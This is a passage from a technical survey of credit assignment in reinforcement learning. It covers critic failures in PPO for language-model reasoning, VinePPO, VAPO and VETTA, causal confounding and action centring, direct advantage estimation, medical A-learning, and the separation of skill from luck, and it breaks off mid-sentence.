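The critics scored well on the usual measure, with explained variance close to one. But for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic often gave high values to solutions almost certain to fail and low values to ones almost certain to succeed. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65 per cent during training. Its errors were larger later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the openings of solutions are similar enough for the critic to memorise their values, while later text is more varied and requires it to generalise.

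In a direct test of ranking, the model wrote five alternative next steps from the same point in a solution, and the critic had to pick the one with the highest true value. For much of training, the critic did about as well as guessing, which would succeed one time in five, and it improved only slightly.

Picking the best step is hard partly because most steps barely change the chance of a correct answer, and when five steps are equally good, none is best. But estimates from a few fresh rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy, so the differences were large enough to measure and the critic was missing them.

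### Replacing the critic with rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues dropped the critic and used the rollouts for training. Their method, VinePPO, needs states that the trainer can return to, which text provides: giving the model the same partial solution again restores the state exactly. From each state s in a training response, the current policy writes K fresh continuations, and their mean return is the value estimate:

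V̂(s) = (1/K) Σₖ Rₖ

The advantage of a step from s to s′ is then

Â = r + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where r is zero until the final step. The estimate uses fresh rollouts both before and after the step, and the original response's own outcome enters only at the end. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy learns only from the original response. To save computation, the method estimates one advantage for each reasoning step and gives it to every token in that step. In the main experiments K was 9.

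In one example, the model had to find the lowest or highest point of a parabola. The two steps in which it completed the square received +0.2 and +0.5, and every other step received zero. In another, the model was given a formula for g(f(x)) and asked for g(4). It set x to 4 instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4, and that step received −0.6. In a third, one step received −0.3 and the next +0.4, although neither contained an error or an insight. The value estimated at the point between two steps is added to the first step's credit and subtracted from the second's, so an estimate that is too low produces this pattern.

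The estimator is unbiased for any number of rollouts, but it can be noisy. Suppose the chance of success is one half both before and after a step. With nine rollouts from each of the two states, the estimated advantage has a variance of 2 × 0.25 / 9, or about 0.056. With one rollout from each, the variance is 0.5, twice the 0.25 variance of the final reward minus a perfect baseline. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised K, the number of rollouts per state, from 1 to 3 and then to 9 for the smaller model, accuracy improved each time.

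VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and methods that train without a critic, on both datasets and with both models. The table compares it with PPO on MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time needed | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

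VinePPO also avoids the memory that PPO needs for a second network, and it achieved higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy. When the trainers sampled more varied responses, VinePPO learned faster, while PPO became unstable at the highest level of variation.

For their PPO runs, Kazemnejad and colleagues searched for the best λ between 0.95 and 1 and settled on 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. A poor critic then makes the updates noisier but does not favour one next step over another, so PPO did not lose because its critic ranked steps badly. VinePPO did better because it measured the effect of each step with less noise. The ranking test explains why PPO could not get the same benefit by lowering λ and relying on its critic.

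The rollouts take much more compute as responses get longer. Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. If a 1,000-token response is split into ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from each step takes about 45,000 extra tokens, since on average about half the response is left to write. A 20,000-token response with steps of the same length would need about 18 million. A response 20 times as long therefore needs 400 times as many extra tokens, which is a strong reason to repair the critic instead.

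### Repairing the critic for long responses

Standard PPO can fail outright on long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced this to two practices carried over from earlier work.

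One cause of the collapse in response length, according to Yuan and colleagues, was starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. Used as a critic, it predicts values that rise as the text gets longer, regardless of its quality. Each rise looks like an improvement caused by the latest token. These false improvements add up over the response, so early tokens receive the most unearned credit.

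The other habit was to compute the critic's training targets with λ = 0.95. At that setting, the final reward barely affects the targets early in a long response, so there the critic learns mainly from its own predictions.

Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) changes both the critic's starting point and its λ. Before the policy starts to learn, the critic trains on responses from a fixed policy until it predicts their actual returns well. After that, the critic keeps λ = 1, so it learns from real outcomes, while the policy's credit still uses λ = 0.95. The score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either change lowered it.

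Yuan and colleagues also argue that combining the two settings adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the value function. This is true of the critic's estimate of the current state, but when λ is below 1, its estimates of later states can add bias, as the easy-state example with GAE showed. With the policy's λ at 0.95, a token's credit in a long response still comes almost entirely from those later estimates. The model nonetheless improved so much that a well-trained critic does seem to pick up useful differences at this scale. This evidence is indirect, since an AIME score does not measure how often the critic would choose the best of five next steps.

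*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The weights in GAE add up to 1/(1 − λ), which this formula makes equal to αl. Credit for a token therefore draws on a fixed fraction of the response instead of a fixed number of tokens. With α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for 20,000, and the window grows from about 50 tokens to 1,000. But the final reward still has a weight of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the first token's credit, whatever the length. Credit for early tokens depends on the critic as much as before, though the critic now has to estimate changes in value over longer stretches, where those changes can be larger.

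VAPO, trained from the model Qwen2.5-32B, scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, where plain PPO scored about 5. *DAPO* (2025), which trains the same model without a critic, reports 50 for its own method and 47 for an earlier one from DeepSeek. The exam has 30 problems a year, so VAPO's lead over DAPO is about three problems. VAPO made seven changes at once, and only some concern the critic. Two of the others came from DAPO, so they cannot explain the lead, but another trains the model to imitate its own correct answers and could have contributed. The results show that a method with a critic can compete on long reasoning problems, but not how much of the ten-point lead comes from better credit for single tokens. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, still lists the accuracy of the value function as an open problem.

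*SPPO* treats the whole response as one action, so the critic no longer has to detect small differences between neighbouring tokens. But every token in a response then receives the same credit.

### Separate values for turns and tokens

Agents that act over many turns offer a middle course, since the value can change a great deal from one turn to the next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, one for the value before each turn and one for the value before each token. The credit for a token combines them:

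credit = A_turn + w (A_token − mean of A_token over the turn)

Subtracting the mean ensures that the turn's advantage determines the average credit for the response, while the token part only redistributes credit within the response. The subtraction also cancels any error that the critic makes equally for every token in the turn. The factor w sets the strength of the redistribution.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded on 95.5 per cent of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, 76.0 per cent of purchases in the simulated shop WebShop and 52.2 per cent of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science exercises. The best rival with a critic reached 94.3, 74.8 and 50.7 per cent. VETTA's lead was larger with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 5.8 points on ALFWorld and 6.4 on WebShop over the best alternative of any kind. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where only success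 was rewarded, VETTA reached 84.9 per cent with a model that reads images, against 78.1 for Turn-PPO, which credits whole turns.

Chen and colleagues also varied the credit and the critic's training separately, using the smaller model on WebShop.

| Credit given to the policy | Values the critic learns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token | Both | 72.8% |
| Token only | Both | 67.4% |
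| Turn only | Both | 59.8% |
| Turn plus token, not centred | Both | 55.0% |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% |

Centring made a difference of nearly 18 points. When the policy received token credit, training the critic on turn values as well as token values made an even larger difference, raising success from 44.8 to 67.4 per cent. Learning the large differences between turns may have given the critic a better representation for judging the small differences between tokens. When the policy received turn credit, though, training the critic on both values lowered success from 68.0 to 59.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues' error ranges come from sampling a trained model's answers several times, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence.

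The centred part is also imprecise about which token deserves credit. Chen and colleagues use no discounting and λ = 1 for tokens, so each token's advantage is the same later reward minus the critic's value before that token. Subtracting the turn's mean advantage cancels the reward and leaves the critic's average value over the turn minus its value before the token. Suppose the value is 0.5 for the first half of a response, until one token raises it to 0.9, where it stays. The tokens up to and including that one receive about +0.2, and those after it about −0.2. The decisive token gets no more credit than the earlier tokens that left the value unchanged, and only an average over many responses can single it out.

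VETTA's critic also keeps only the first two of the 28 layers in the network from which the policy started. Compared with a full-depth critic, this cut the time spent on the critic by 87 per cent on ALFWorld and 91 per cent on WebShop, and the agents succeeded more often. If critics failed to capture the effects of actions because they lacked capacity, the deeper one should have done better, although 150 updates may have been too few to train it well.

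## When does the state bias credit, and which estimators resist it?

In the running example, the good action had the higher success rate overall because the policy took each action half the time in both states. Now suppose that the agent takes the good action 20 per cent of the time in the easy state and 80 per cent of the time in the hard one, as it might if it took more care over tasks that looked difficult. In 1,000 runs, the expected results are:

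| State | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 successes in 100 runs (0.90) | 320 successes in 400 runs (0.80) |
| Hard | 80 successes in 400 runs (0.20) | 10 successes in 100 runs (0.10) |
| Both | 170 successes in 500 runs (0.34) | 330 successes in 500 runs (0.66) |

The good action is better by 0.10 in each state, yet it looks worse by 0.32 when the states are pooled. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because easy tasks make up 20 per cent of the good action's runs and 80 per cent of the bad action's. That difference of 60 percentage points, multiplied by the 0.70 gap between the states, lowers the good action's pooled result relative to the bad action's by 0.42, and its real advantage of 0.10 offsets only part of that.

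This error is a bias, so collecting more runs does not help. A million runs would give the wrong answer with great precision.

### Why the policy gradient survives

The policy gradient gives the right answer from the same runs, even without a baseline, because the score measures each action against the policy's probabilities in the same state. Let a be 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and let π(s) be the probability of the good action in state s. If a parameter shifts the log-odds of the good action, the score is a − π(s). In the easy state, a success after the good action pushes the parameter up by 0.8, and a success after the bad action pushes it down by only 0.2. Successes follow the bad action about three and a half times as often there, but each counts a quarter as much. The average update is +0.016 in both states, so training makes the good action more likely in each.

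This protection depends on using the probability that applied in each state. If a trainer used the overall rate of 0.5 in both states, the average update would be −0.08 and training would favour the bad action. A second agent trained to imitate this agent's successful runs, without seeing which tasks were easy, also learns to prefer the bad action, because only 34 per cent of those runs contain the good one.

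Even when the gradient is right on average, a network can latch on to accidental links between state and action that the policy's own habits create. *Breaking Habits* (2025) argues that training on advantages weakens these links, because the advantage scales the update for each action by the probability of not choosing it. With two actions this follows from the definition:

A(s, good) = (1 − π(s)) [Q(s, good) − Q(s, bad)]

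In the easy state, the rare good action has an advantage of +0.08 and the common bad action has an advantage of −0.02. Rare actions therefore get more weight and common ones less. In three test environments, agents trained on advantages did better in situations away from their usual paths.

### The advantage as a causal effect

A causal effect, like credit, depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Corcoll and Vicente, 2020) adopts Halpern and Hitchcock's proposal to compare an event with what would normally happen. If the normal outcome is the policy's average return from that state, an action's effect is its advantage. Corcoll and Vicente point out that doing nothing is not a neutral comparison, because an agent that stands still while an enemy approaches affects its own survival.

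Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, reached the same interpretation from the statistical theory of treatment effects. They also explain that it needs no special causal methods in the usual reinforcement learning setting, because the agent observes the whole state and so there are no hidden confounders. A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome. In the reversal example, task difficulty is a confounder because it affects both which action the agent takes and how likely the agent is to succeed. Comparing actions within each state removes its influence.

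Zhang lists two conditions for this comparison to give a causal effect when the data are records of past runs. The first is conditional exchangeability: once we know the recorded state, knowing which action was chosen must not help predict how well either action would have turned out. In practice, the recorded state must contain every common cause of the action and the outcome. The second is positivity, which requires each action to have some chance of occurring in the state.

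Medical statisticians work with the same conditions. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, note that a trial satisfies the first condition by design if it randomises treatment at every decision. Nobody can verify that condition from records of ordinary medical care, because a doctor may have reacted to something that was not recorded.

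A learning agent is closer to the trial, because its policy computes probabilities from the state and then draws an action at random. The first condition therefore holds if the record contains everything the policy received as input. Positivity is harder to maintain, since training makes a policy more certain and some actions become very rare.

### Centring the action

If the agent's probabilities are known, a trainer can estimate the action effect without modelling the state at all. With two actions, any reward can be written as

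R = f(s) + a g(s) + ε

Here f(s) is the expected reward for action 0, g(s) is the effect of taking action 1 instead, and ε is noise that averages zero after either action. Multiplying the reward by a − π(s) and averaging over the runs in state s gives

E[(a − π(s)) R | s] = f(s) E[a − π(s) | s] + g(s) E[(a − π(s)) a | s]

= 0 + g(s) π(s) (1 − π(s))

The first term is zero because a equals π(s) on average, so f can be any function. Dividing by π(s)(1 − π(s)) leaves g(s). This method is called action centring. In the running example, f is 0.8 in the easy state and 0.1 in the hard one, and g is 0.10 in both.

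| State and action | Share of the state's runs | Success rate | a − π(s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.144 |
| Easy, bad | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.128 |
| Hard, good | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.032 |
| Hard, bad | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.016 |

The products add up to 0.016 in each state, and dividing by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 gives the correct effect of 0.10. Adding 100 to every reward in the easy state would not change the total, because the good action's share would rise by 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 and the bad action's would fall by the same amount. The weight a − π(s) is also the score from the policy gradient, which is why the reversal did not affect the gradient.

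Centring removes the bias but not the noise. In this example, the standard error of the centred estimate falls to the size of the effect after about 312 runs, or about 67 if the trainer also subtracts V(s) from each reward.

Because of the division by π(s)(1 − π(s)), the number of runs needed grows as positivity comes closer to failing. If the agent took the good action only 1 per cent of the time in the easy state, the same precision would take about 1,000 runs in that state, even with V(s) subtracted, and at zero per cent no number of runs would be enough.

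### Direct advantage estimation

Most runs contain many actions, and a trainer sees only their combined result. Pan and colleagues extended centring to this case. Their network produces a number f(s,a) for each action, and the method subtracts the policy's average from it:

Â(s,a) = f(s,a) − Σₐ′ π(a′|s) f(s,a′)

Whatever the network produces, these estimates average zero in every state, as true advantages do. Training then adjusts the network so that the estimates along a run add up as nearly as possible to its return, by minimising

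E[(G − Σₜ γᵗ Â(sₜ,aₜ))²]

Pan and colleagues prove that the best solution is the true advantage for every state and action the policy can reach. For a single decision between two actions, the method reduces to the calculation above. Any centred estimate then has the form c(s)(a − π(s)), and least squares sets c to 0.016 / 0.16 = 0.10. Pan and colleagues describe the method as learning to distribute the return rather than to predict it. The practical version also learns state values, so it can train on short stretches of a run.

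"Direct Advantage Estimation" gives another reason to learn the advantage directly. Suppose an agent passes through 128 states in a fixed order and in each chooses "up", which pays 1, or "down", which pays 0. The Q of the first action includes the rewards from all the later states, so it changes whenever the policy changes in any of them. The advantage of "up" in any state is 1 − π(up), which depends only on the policy in that state. In this task, direct advantage estimation came close to the true advantages, while GAE remained noisy. But the agent trained with GAE learned faster at first, because direct advantage estimation relies on a network whose early estimates are badly wrong.

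With the standard network, direct advantage estimation had a higher average score during training than GAE in 32 of 49 Atari games and a lower one in 10. The other 7 showed no clear difference. Its lead over GAE grew with larger networks. The method sums over all the actions in a state, so Pan and colleagues restricted it to tasks with a finite set of actions. They also expect it to help less when each action leads to a separate branch of future states, because the advantage then depends on later behaviour as much as Q does. This may often be the case in text generation.

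The original method learns only from runs of the current policy. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) extends it to runs from a different policy by adding a term for chance events that follow the action. The solution is unique if the other policy has some chance of producing every possible transition, which is a strong form of positivity.

### From patients to phone messages

Medical statisticians had developed action centring well before it reached deep reinforcement learning. A doctor who treats a patient over several visits faces a sequence of decisions, and the patient's condition usually affects the outcome more than any one treatment does. Schulte and colleagues write the action value for a choice between two treatments as

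Q(s,a) = h(s) + a C(s)

where s is everything known about the patient. The better treatment depends only on whether C(s) is positive. Q-learning, as medical statisticians use the term, models the whole of Q, including h. Advantage learning, or A-learning, models only the contrast C and the probability of each treatment. Murphy proposed one version in 2003 and Robins another in 2004.

Robins's version, g-estimation, looks for the contrast that would explain away any remaining link between treatment and outcome. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* gives its equation for the last decision. When the contrast is a single number ψ, it becomes

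Σᵢ (Yᵢ − aᵢψ)(aᵢ − E[a|sᵢ]) = 0

where Yᵢ is the outcome for patient i. The first bracket removes the supposed effect of the treatment from the outcome. If ψ is right, what remains depends on the patient's condition and chance, and it has no correlation with the centred treatment in the second bracket. In the running example the equation becomes 0.016 − 0.16ψ = 0, so ψ is again 0.10.

Murphy's version of A-learning models regrets, which measure how much worse a treatment is than the best one available. The bad action has a regret of 0.10 in both states and the good action has none, however often the policy takes each. For a series of decisions, A-learning starts with the last treatment and works backwards. It estimates that treatment's effect, then adds the treatment's regret to each patient's outcome. The sum estimates the outcome the patient would have had with the best final treatment,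 and A-learning uses it as the outcome for the previous decision.

In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to an agent that learns while it acts, using HeartSteps, a phone app that can suggest a walk up to five times a day. How much a person walks without a prompt depends on work, weather, habits and many things the phone cannot measure, and the pattern changes over time. The effect of a prompt may be much simpler. They therefore let the reward for sending no prompt be any function, even one that changes abruptly, and modelled only the effect of a prompt. They kept the probability of sending one between 0.2 and 0.8, partly to avoid neglecting or overwhelming the user. These limits also guarantee positivity.

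Greenewald and colleagues proved that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy within those limits grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, however complicated the unprompted behaviour is. When that behaviour changes over time, a standard method's shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of decisions, in which case the method never learns. Using 33,797 decision points from a HeartSteps study, they estimated that their method would increase step counts by 3.9 per cent over sending messages at random with a fixed probability, against 1.6 per cent for the standard method. They calculated both figures from old data, without running the methods on new users.

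Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis handled many actions in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (2018) by describing each action with a list of features and subtracting the policy's average features in the current state. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the state's part of the reward based on everything that happened earlier, provided the adversary commits to it before the agent acts. Ordinary regression on uncentred features stays biased however much data it gets. In simulations, the centred method did slightly worse than its rivals when the state added nothing to the reward and much better when it did.

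The work also shows why the agent must act at random. Most algorithms for this kind of problem choose the action that looks best given the past, with no randomness. The chosen action's features then equal their average, so the centred features are always zero and the estimator can't learn from them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that every such algorithm has a shortfall of at least half the number of rounds on some problem. *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (2025) has since tightened the error bounds for centred regression, and *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) applies it to finding the best action in as few trials as possible.

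### When the model of the state is wrong

Centring needs the right probabilities. A trainer can read them from the policy, but a patient's file does not say how likely the doctor was to choose each treatment, so a statistician has to estimate this. The remedy is to estimate the state's part of the reward as well. With estimates π̂ and f̂, the statistician looks for the ψ that makes the average of

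(a − π̂(s)) (R − f̂(s) − aψ)

equal to zero. If ψ is the true effect, the average in state s works out as

(π(s) − π̂(s)) (f(s) − f̂(s))

This is the error in the probability multiplied by the error in the state model. If either error is zero in every state, the estimate of the action effect is right on average in large samples. Statisticians call this double robustness. The table shows the estimated effect in the running example, where a wrong model uses the same number for both states.

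| | Right state model | Wrong state model |
|---|---|---|
| Right probabilities | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong probabilities | 0.10 | −0.32 |

When an action's effect is small, slight errors in both models can still bias the estimate. Suppose π̂ is 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, and f̂ is 0.7 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.1. Each error is only 0.10, but the estimated effect falls from 0.10 to about 0.05.

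Q-learning relies on the state model alone. If its regression for the running example includes the action but not the state, it returns the pooled difference of −0.32 and recommends the bad action. With the right state term, it returns 0.10. Schulte and colleagues explain why the right term is hard to find when there are several decisions. Q-learning computes the value of a patient's later condition on the assumption that the doctor will then choose the better treatment, so that value contains a maximum over treatments. Even if a straight-line model is exactly right for the last decision, the maximum puts a kink in the function the previous decision's model must fit.

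A-learning is more robust than a fuller model, but its estimates are less precise when the fuller model is correct. Barrett, Henderson and Rosthøj (2013), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, compared g-estimation with regret-regression, another way of estimating Murphy's regrets. In their simulations, regret-regression was the most efficient when its models were correct, and g-estimation was more robust when they were not. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* studies a simple doubly robust method that works much like Q-learning but weights the regressions with a model of the treatment. It is consistent if either the regression model or the treatment model is correct.

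When an agent learns from its own runs, the probabilities are exact, so the top row of the table applies. A critic's errors about the current state then don't bias the credit, but its errors about later states can still bias GAE.

### When a common cause is hidden

Hidden information does not always bias credit. Suppose an agent cannot see whether a task is easy or hard and chooses its actions from what it has seen so far. The difficulty affects the result, but it can affect the choice only through observations already in the record. Comparing actions taken after the same history is then unbiased, and it gives the difference in their results averaged over the tasks that could have produced that history.

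*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) builds on this by replacing the state with the full history of observations, actions and rewards. The solution is unique for the histories that the policy can produce, provided the policy that gathered the data can produce them too. Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on 47 Atari games that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so the past matters. The agent performed about as well as Rainbow, an established method, with a tenth of the data.

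Credit can be biased when whoever chose the action knew something that the record omits. This can happen when a human expert or a model with access to more information wrote the runs, or when the trainer cut part of the agent's input from the log. Zhang gives an example in which even the sign of an action's credit cannot be recovered. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The visible text is always the same, the action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1.

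Suppose an operator can either restart a stalled server (action 1) or wait (action 0). The operator can see on a monitor whether a process has hung (Z = 1), but the log doesn't record Z. The operator restarts the server when a process has hung and waits when none has, and the problem always goes away. Two different worlds would produce this log.

| Hidden cause | Operator's action and reward | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
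|---|---|---|---|
| Process hung | Restart, 1 | Wait, 0 | Wait, 1 |
| No process hung | Wait, 1 | Restart, 1 | Restart, 0 |

In world 1, restarting always works and waiting works half the time, so restarting has an effect of +0.5. In world 2, waiting always works, but a needless restart destroys work in progress, so restarting has an effect of −0.5. The two worlds differ only in what would have followed the actions the operator did not take. Their logs are identical, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can tell them apart, however many runs it has. Zhang's survey is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but readers can check this argument from the table.

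The two worlds are also the extremes consistent with the log. Restarting worked in the half of cases where the operator did it, and the log has no data on whether it would have worked in the other half. Restarting every time would therefore succeed between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. The same is true of waiting, so the effect lies somewhere between −0.5 and +0.5. If the labels "easy" and "hard" were missing from the reversal example, the effect of the good action would lie between −0.66 and +0.34 by the same reasoning. When the reward is either 0 or 1, this range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so we can never tell from the data alone which action is better.

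Logging the hidden variable would not be enough here, because the operator always restarts the server when a process has hung and never restarts it otherwise, so positivity fails in both states. Someone has to try the other action, either by restoring the state or by choosing at random in new cases. If the operator tossed a coin each time, a quarter of the attempts would fail, and the first failure would show which world it was, because only waiting can fail in world 1 and only restarting can fail in world 2.

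## How can an action be separated from luck?

Comparing actions within the same state removes the effect of the state but not the effect of luck, which accounts for half the variance of the outcome in the running example. In "Skill or Luck?", Pan and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with a lottery. Two people choose numbers, and one wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected return, so the winner's choice deserves no more credit than the loser's.

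Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as the moves of an imaginary player, nature, who chooses the next state after each of the agent's actions. Nature's moves then have advantages of their own:

B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s,a]

B measures how much better the next state is than the average of the states that could have followed the action. The return of any run then splits exactly:

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

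The return equals the value of the starting state plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and of chance (luck). This holds because A + γB at each step equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the intermediate values cancel when we add up the steps.

Suppose an agent chooses between two queues of tasks. One queue gives an easy task 60 per cent of the time, and the other does so 40 per cent of the time. The agent then works on the task in two steps, and success brings a reward of 1. The agent picks each available action half the time, and there is no discounting. In the run below, the agent picks the worse queue but happens to draw an easy task. The final success counts as nature's last move.

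| Action | V before | Q | Advantage | V after | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the worse queue | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.85 | +0.42 |
| Takes the bad action | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Takes the better last action | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.25 |

The starting value (0.50), total skill (−0.07) and total luck (+0.57) add up to the return of 1. The agent succeeded even though its choices were, on balance, worse than its average.

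How much of a result counts as luck depends on whose moves we assign to nature. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, analysed about 150,000 poker hands played against the program DeepStack. For most players, the cards alone explained between 0 and 2 per cent of the variance in profit per hand. This figure comes from a neural network that predicts profit from the cards, so it would be too low if the network missed some of their influence. Cloud and Laber also warn that chance's share of the variance does not measure how lucky a game is. Rock paper scissors has no cards or dice, so the same calculation gives chance a share of zero, even though a player who picks at random makes every result a matter of luck. In Pan and Schölkopf's identity, the opponent's choice counts as nature's move. Against a random opponent, every action has a Q of 0, so all the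 advantages are zero and the whole result is luck.

Estimating the luck term requires knowing roughly what else could have happened. Pan and Schölkopf train a separate network to sort transitions into a limited number of types and estimate how probable each type is. They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 random seeds and 10 million frames of training per agent. In the deterministic games, adding the luck term made no difference. In the games with chance events, the agent with both the advantage and luck terms did best, followed by the agent with only the advantage term, then the agent with neither. The extra network adds computation and settings to tune.

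### Paying for changes in the predicted return

An older approach gives each step an immediate reward for how much it changes the predicted return. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced it for tasks with long delays before the reward. As *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes it, RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's return and splits the prediction into contributions from each state-action pair. In one test task, learning from full returns took about 3 times as long as RUDDER when the reward came after 10 steps, and about 19 times as long when it came after 50.

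However, a change in predicted return includes luck. With perfect state values, the three actions in the example would receive +0.35, −0.15 and +0.30. Each figure is the action's advantage plus the luck that followed it, so choosing the worse queue would receive +0.35 even though its advantage is −0.07.

If the network reads each action together with its state, as RUDDER's does, the luck is credited to the next action. The predictions after the three actions are then 0.43, 0.80 and 0.75. Picking the worse queue receives −0.07, which is correct, but the bad action after it receives +0.37, because the prediction only then rises from drawing an easy task. A trainer would need another state baseline to remove the luck.

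Luck averages zero after any given action, so it adds noise but not bias to the credit when the state values are exact. The worse queue receives +0.35 in 40 per cent of runs and −0.35 in the rest, which averages to the correct −0.07. The noise matters when a trainer has few runs or looks for the decisive step in a single one. It disappears when the agent's own text fully determines the next state, as in a mathematics problem, because B is then zero and the change in value is exactly the advantage. VinePPO's step credit and process rewards based on changes in the probability of success therefore avoid this noise in mathematics problems, but not in tasks where a web page or another person responds.

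Later redistribution methods either fit a proxy reward for every step so that the rewards along a run add up to its return, or spread the return evenly across the steps. Unlike direct advantage estimation, these methods do not force the proxy rewards in each state to average zero. In a task with a single decision, the fitted rewards would be the action values, so the credit would again include the effect of the state.

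### Working backwards from the outcome

Instead of predicting the return from the action, a trainer can ask how strongly the return points to the action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define the hindsight probability h(a|s,g) as the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the return turned out to be g. By Bayes' rule,

h(a|s,g) / π(a|s) = P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

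If the action makes the return more likely, the ratio is above 1. If the action makes no difference, the ratio is exactly 1. Now multiply each return by the inverse ratio and average over the runs that begin with action a:

E[(π/h) G | s,a] = Σ_g g P(g|s,a) · P(g|s)/P(g|s,a) = Σ_g g P(g|s) = V(s)

The weighted returns average to the state value, so subtracting them from the actual returns gives the advantage:

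A(s,a) = E[(1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s,G)) G | s,a]

In the running example, with each action equally likely, a failure has a return of 0, so it earns no credit. The table shows the credit for a success.

| State and action | h after a success | Credit for a success | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good | 0.53 | +0.056 | +0.05 |
| Easy, bad | 0.47 | −0.063 | −0.05 |
| Hard, good | 0.67 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
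| Hard, bad | 0.33 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

A bad action gets negative credit even when it succeeds. With exact hindsight probabilities, the variance of the gradient estimate falls to about 0.002, from 0.0313 with a state baseline, so about 3 runs would give as precise an estimate as 50 runs with the baseline.

That saving is partly an illusion, because knowing h exactly means already knowing how the actions affect the outcome. If the trainer estimates both π and h by counting cases in the same runs, the formula reduces to the action's average return minus the overall average, with the usual noise. In the easy state, a network that learns h has to tell 0.53 from 0.50, a difference that reflects the same small action effect. Hindsight can help in a single decision like this only if the network applies what it learned in other states.

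A version that conditions on later states offers a clearer gain:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (h(a|s,sₖ)/π(a|s)) Rₖ]

Here k counts the steps after the action, and the average covers all runs from s, whichever action they began with. One run can therefore update the values of several actions. If an action does not affect the chance of reaching a state, the ratio is 1, and the reward there and its noise drop out of the advantage.

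The return version fails when some action cannot produce a return that others can. Suppose the good action always gives a return of 0.9 in the easy state and the bad one always gives 0.8. The return then identifies the action, so h is 1 for whichever action the agent took. The formula gives credits of 0.45 and 0.40 instead of +0.05 and −0.05, and most of that credit is the value of the state.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small problems, averaging 100 runs. In one problem, the first choice determined the final reward, and random rewards came in between. The state version performed best despite the noise, while the return version did no better than an ordinary policy gradient because it had to model the noise. In another problem, the agent could not see which of two states its action had led to, and the state version failed while the return version still helped. Two years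 later, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described the method as still largely theoretical and demonstrated only on very simple problems.

### Baselines that include later events

A trainer can also subtract luck once it can be observed. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with strangers and makes mistakes, but wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A normal baseline is based on an average teammate and gives the team an even chance of winning, so Alice's mistakes get credit for the win. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, which is known after the match and which Alice did not cause, would be close to the actual result and leave little credit for Alice's play.

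Let Φ be a summary of what happened later. Using V(s,Φ), the expected return given both the state and Φ, as the baseline adds

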